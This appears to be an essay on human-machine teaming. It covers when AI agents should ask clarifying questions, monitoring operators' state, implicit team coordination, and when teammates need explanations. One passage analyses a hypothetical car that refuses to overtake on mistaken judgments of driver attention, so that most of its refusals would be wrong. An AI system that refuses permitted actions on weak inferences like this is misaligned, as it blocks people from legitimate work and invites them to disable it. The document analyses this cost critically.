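An agent should ask if a wrong guess would cost more, on average, than the question. Say its best guess is 80% likely to be right, a mistake wastes 30 minutes, and a question takes up two minutes of the user's time. Guessing then costs

0.2 × 30 = 6 minutes

on average, so the agent should ask, provided that the answer would settle the matter. It should guess only if it is more than about 93% sure. If a mistake is hard to undo, as when the agent sends an email, it should ask even when it is nearly certain.

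Agents differ greatly in how often they ask questions when instructions are unclear. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), which tested this with instructions for managing computer systems, Claude Haiku asked in 38% to 45% of runs and DeepSeek-v4 in 1.7%. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes five cases with ambiguous verbs, such as "finalize", which could mean save or send. None of the models pointed out the ambiguity. According to *AM-Bench* (2026), agents also seldom ask about unclear constraints, such as which data they may open or which changes need approval.

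Asking more questions won't help the machine if they are the wrong ones. Only 24% of the 609 questions in the study by Li, Cao and colleagues were about something the user had left out, and requiring GPT-6 Astra to ask a question wasn't enough to recover its lost performance.

A briefing at the start can't replace questions during the task, because many gaps become visible only once the work has begun. In tests by Trinh and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 asked for 61% of the missing facts when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had the task description alone.

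Agents can learn to ask better questions. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) found that prompting alone made models ask every time or ask vaguely, and introduced a training method that rewards useful questions. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model to ask more selectively. The model also completed more tasks, and the improvement carried over to a different kind of work.

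### Watching the person

Answering questions takes up a person's attention, so designers also want machines to infer the person's state from cameras, eye trackers or heart-rate monitors. The main privacy objection is that employers, police or insurers could later use the same data against the person. An operator who expects a supervisor to see recordings like those from Uber's test car has a reason to hide tiredness instead of reporting it.

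One remedy is to analyse the video in the car and keep only the result, such as whether the driver has looked at the road. This protects the driver's privacy but gives investigators less evidence after an accident. The EU's AI Act bans systems that infer workers' emotions from their faces, voices or other biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. It doesn't count tiredness as an emotion, so the ban doesn't cover a monitor that detects a drowsy pilot.

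The machine may also misjudge the person. Imagine that a car refuses to overtake when it thinks the driver hasn't checked the road. It detects 90% of careless approvals but also wrongly refuses 10% of careful ones. If 5% of approvals are careless, the probability that a refusal is justified is

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.32

so about two in three refusals would be mistaken, and drivers would probably look for a way to switch the monitor off. If three-quarters of approvals were careless, the figure would be 96%. The same monitor could therefore be useful on a road with a poor view and a nuisance elsewhere. A driver can also look straight at an oncoming car without noticing it, which an eye tracker would miss.

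Judging people by their background has similar problems. In the tests by Li, Cao and colleagues, agents completed 50.4% of the requirements for simulated experts but 40.2% for simulated older adults. Showing GPT-6 Astra the user's profile wasn't enough to recover the loss. An agent that knows only that a user is 70 and retired may simplify a task even though the user is a former engineer who wants every detail.

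People can correct a machine's mistaken beliefs about them more easily if the machine states those beliefs. For example, a car could tell the driver, "You don't seem to have checked the mirror", instead of refusing to overtake, and let the driver look again or confirm that they had checked. Some drivers would confirm without looking, so the car would still need to be able to abort the manoeuvre.

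## Can a team share awareness without causal explanation?

Asking, reporting and explaining take up teammates' attention, and experienced human teams often manage with little of each. People who have trained together for years can get through an emergency with a few words. If they can share awareness without explaining themselves, perhaps machines can too.

### Coordinating with few words

Psychologists call this implicit coordination. Under Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty's 1999 definition, people coordinate implicitly when they anticipate what their teammates will need, and explicitly when they respond to requests. Implicit coordination can therefore involve talking, as long as nobody had to ask. A common measure, the anticipation ratio, is the number of messages a team sends divided by the number of requests. A team that sends 60 messages, 20 of them requests, has a ratio of 3.

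The US Navy tested whether teams can learn to work this way. It wanted to improve decisions under stress after incidents such as the cruiser *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988, which killed all 290 people on board. Green (1994), a naval officer who took part in the experiment, describes it in *The Effectiveness of Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training on Team Performance*. Teams of five ran a simulated combat information centre in the Arabian Gulf, where they often couldn't tell who was hostile. They learned to notice when a colleague was overloaded and to help without being asked. The officer in charge also gave regular assessments of the situation, so the others only had to report information that didn't fit.

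Serfaty (1996), in *Team Coordination as a Model for Multi-Agent Interaction Training*, reported that the training significantly improved the performance of teams drawn from 60 officers, especially under high stress, and that team members anticipated each other's needs more. Green analysed the six teams at one of the two sites and also found that the training helped, but found no conclusive effect of stress. The 60 officers formed only 12 teams, so the extra benefit under stress is less certain than the overall benefit of the training.

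The team researcher Nancy Cooke told Serfaty about a similar pattern on the podcast MindWorks. She said good teams talked less than poor ones because they mentioned only the important parts of a situation.

Talking less also saves time, and the last of the ten challenges for machine teammates is to help limit the time and effort that coordination takes. Suppose each of an operator's drones makes 12 decisions an hour and takes ten seconds to explain each one. Explanations would take up ten minutes of every hour with five drones and the whole hour with 30. *Multi-Agent Systems* (Gal and Grosz, 2022) describes an algorithm that selects the information most relevant to each member of a team. In a laboratory study, people got more done and found the work less demanding with this algorithm than with standard approaches.

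But teams that communicate less don't necessarily perform better. The meta-analysis *Does team communication represent a one-size-fits-all approach?* (Marlow, Lacerenza and colleagues, 2018) found that performance was more closely related to the quality of communication than to its frequency. The link between communication and performance was also stronger in teams whose members knew each other well, so practised teams still depend on what they say. Overload may also matter less than the argument for limiting communication implies, at least in some settings. A study of management teams, *Coordination, Overload and Team Performance* (Lerch, Cadiz and colleagues, 1998), found that good coordination predicted success but freedom from overload didn't.

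Practised teams can stay quiet because they already share a lot of knowledge, much of it causal. A sailor who knows why a descending aircraft would worry the officer in charge can report one without being asked. The Navy teams had also just heard what their leader thought was going on. They needed fewer explanations during the action because they had received some beforehand.

*Implicit Coordination Strategies for Effective Team Communication* (Butchibabu et al., 2016) offers better evidence that people can coordinate without giving reasons. Thirteen teams of four collected coloured blocks from the rooms of a simulated building. Teammates couldn't see or speak to one another and had to choose their messages from menus. In the hardest task, which required six blocks in a set order of colours, the five fastest teams relied more on messages about what someone was going to do next, and less on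 reports of what had just happened, than the five slowest did (p = 0.039).

A message such as "I'm going to fetch the red block" is a forecast without a reason, but in this game the reason was obvious because everyone knew which colours the team needed. The comparison can't show that these messages made the teams faster, since better players may simply have planned further ahead.

Machines have not always learned to offer information without being asked. In one remotely piloted aircraft simulation, people had to request it from their software teammate. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Lyons, Sycara and colleagues, 2021) reports that crews with a software member in such a simulation did as well as novice human crews but worse than crews with an expert member.

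### Different but compatible pictures

Another argument against the need for explanation comes from distributed situation awareness, the theory that awareness belongs to the whole system of people and equipment. Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon and colleagues, who developed the theory in Britain from 2006, argue that teammates with different jobs need different pictures of the situation, and that these only have to be compatible. The team works well if the right information reaches the right member in time.

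The supply robot could track the depth of the water and the slope of the path, while the soldiers in the squad track the enemy and how much water they have left. The robot would radio "ridge, 14:30", and the soldiers would plan around that.

Endsley answered in 2015 that a display contains data but isn't aware of anything, because awareness requires someone to perceive and understand the data. The Uber car's software, for example, had detected an object that the operator didn't know about. Calling the system partly aware could hide the fact that the person who was supposed to act was unaware. Supporters of the distributed view can reply that their theory also counts this as a failure, since the information never reached her. Endsley's point is also stronger for gauges than for an AI agent that can describe what a situation means and predict what will happen next.

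Endsley also objected that critics had misdescribed shared awareness. Her definition required teammates to have the same awareness only of what they both need to know, not of the whole situation. In practice, the two sides are fairly close. Both would want the robot and the soldiers to agree on the meeting point and time, but would let the rest of their awareness differ.

Compatible pictures still depend on one party knowing what to pass on and the other noticing it. "Ten Challenges for Making Automation a 'Team Player'" gives a first-hand example from an army exercise. An important event appeared on a large shared display, but the brigade commander couldn't tell whether a staff member had seen it and phoned to check.

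It is also hard to predict which facts a teammate will need. "Ridge, 14:30" is enough as long as the soldiers wait at the meeting point. If they get thirsty and walk back along the track to meet the robot sooner, they will reach a ford that is too deep to cross. To avoid this, they would need to know the reason for the robot's detour, which seemed an unnecessary detail when they planned to wait.

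### Tools instead of teammates

Designers could also avoid the problem by building machines that people control as tools. Ben Shneiderman, who objects to the word "teammate", argues that a machine can be highly automated and still leave people in control. A digital camera sets the focus and exposure, but the photographer can preview the picture, change the settings and decide when to shoot. The photographer doesn't need an explanation of how the camera set the exposure, because a bad exposure is easy to see and correct.

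Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass challenged the team model in 2007, arguing that robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self, so people may find them untrustworthy and reject them as teammates. They proposed looking for other ways to organise groups of people and robots.

Lyons and colleagues defend the team view by comparing an autopilot with a drone wingman. A pilot will readily trust an autopilot to keep an aircraft stable, but would probably balk at flying a dangerous mission with a drone instead of a trusted human wingman. The autopilot does a fixed job that the pilot can easily check. With the drone, the pilot has to give up control and hope that it will understand the threats and help when needed. Shneiderman's approach works well for a camera because a photographer can retake the picture, but a pilot under attack may have no time to check the drone's decision, let alone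 reverse it.

In this position, a reason can replace some of the control the person has lost. Lyons and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Chien and others in which people complied with a route planner's suggestions twice as often when they could see its reasons for re-routing a drone. Greater compliance isn't always better, since people may follow bad advice. But once the reasons were shown, people's trust in the planner no longer predicted whether they complied, which suggests that they were judging the suggestion itself instead of relying on their general opinion of the planner.

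In one survey that Lyons and colleagues describe, about a third of the workers already saw a technology they considered intelligent as a teammate, though that doesn't show that the technology behaved like one. Calling it a tool wouldn't make explanations unnecessary. Shneiderman himself recommends audit trails, like an aircraft's flight recorder, and interfaces that help users understand what a system has done.

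### Learning what a machine does without knowing why

People predict what many machines will do from experience alone. Most people who use a lift don't know, and don't need to know, how it decides where to stop first.

A team can share awareness without causal explanation even when a teammate's behaviour looks strange. Lyons and colleagues describe a video game in which two ships attack a fortress. One draws the fortress's fire, which opens its shield, and the other shoots through the gap. Some software players learned to spin constantly as they flew, possibly because the game registered collisions only at the centre of the ship. The spinning has no obvious purpose, but a human shooter can still cooperate with them.

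How far experience can be trusted depends on how much of it there is. If a machine has behaved as expected on all of n occasions, the highest chance of a surprise next time that is still consistent with this record, at 95% confidence, is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 300 occasions, the limit is about 1%. If an update then changes the machine in unknown ways, the count starts again, and 20 good runs lower the limit only to 14%. The formula also assumes that conditions stay the same.

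A machine can change those conditions just by repeating the same action. Humr, Canan and Demir (2024), in *Expansion of situations theory for exploring shared awareness in human-intelligent autonomous systems*, give the example of a drone that always took off from the same spot. Each take-off deepened the dents in the runway, until the programmed thrust was no longer enough to move the drone. The operators had to cancel the flight and investigate. Similarly, engineers had to vary the routes of self-driving mining trucks because the trucks were wearing deep tracks into the road.

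The drone's long record of successful take-offs didn't help its operators once it was stuck. Like the crew of the *John S. McCain*, they needed to know the cause to choose a remedy, since moving the drone a metre to the left would get it out of a hole but wouldn't fix a weak motor.

### When the substitutes run out

Teammates with the same data can draw different conclusions from it. Situations theory, which Humr and colleagues extend to human-machine teams, tries to describe how this happens. In this theory, an agent is aware of only part of reality, and its perspective on that part determines what the information means to it.

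Suppose a soldier and a robot both see a truck stopped on a bridge. The soldier thinks it has broken down, while the robot's software classifies it as an enemy roadblock. Both plan to take a longer route, but when a tow truck arrives, only the soldier heads back to the bridge. If each had explained why they were avoiding the bridge, they would have discovered the difference before they separated.

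Humr and colleagues go further and conclude that machines are unlikely to share awareness with people in the near future. They argue that machines have too few ways of sensing and responding, can't reason about what might have been, and have nothing to lose. The second reason is out of date. The third would also rule out an analyst who watches a patrol on video from another country, who is in no danger but can still share awareness with the soldiers.

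New situations also weaken the case for relying on practice. According to *Building team effectiveness through adaptation* (2019), a change in the task can leave a team with a shared mental model that no longer fits, and the team then has to adjust how much it coordinates implicitly or explicitly. A long history together may not help a team adapt. *Team coordination dynamics* reports an experiment in which people returned for a second session with either the same teammates or new ones and faced unexpected obstacles. The newly mixed teams adapted better, though all their members had already practised in another team.

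Teams formed at short notice may have no such practice. Cramton (2001) identified five ways dispersed teams fail to establish mutual knowledge, including difficulty interpreting silence. Silence in a practised crew usually means that everything is going to plan, but in a new team it may mean that someone disagrees, hasn't read the message or never received it.

Even an experienced team may have to relearn how its machine behaves if the machine keeps learning. Gal and Grosz note that an update can make a system more accurate overall but less useful to people for whom its predictions no longer work. If an update corrects 15 mistakes in 100 cases and introduces five new ones, the system gets ten more cases right. But a user who has learned to rely on it in those five cases will now be wrong to do so. One remedy Gal and Grosz describe is to tailor updates to each user. This made a system both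 more accurate and more consistent with people's expectations than untailored updates did. Tailoring reduces surprises, but users still need to know about the changes that remain.

The table lists the conditions that suit each of these substitutes. A team can move from one row to another within minutes, for example when a familiar machine breaks down.

| Condition | What is usually enough | When teammates need a cause |
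|---|---|---|
| Practised team, familiar task | Shared training and unrequested reports | The task changes and the training no longer fits |
| Teammates with separate jobs | Brief reports of the facts both need | Someone makes a plan that the sender didn't foresee |
| Machine whose work a person can check and undo | A preview or live display, and easy control | There is no time to check |
| Stable machine in stable conditions | Experience of how it behaves | It does something unexpected |
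| Machine that has just had an update | A briefing on what has changed | It acts in a way the briefing didn't cover |
| Team formed at short notice | Clear roles, and messages about what each member will do next | Members interpret the same facts differently |
| Failure with several possible causes | A safe stop, if one is possible | Before anyone chooses a remedy |
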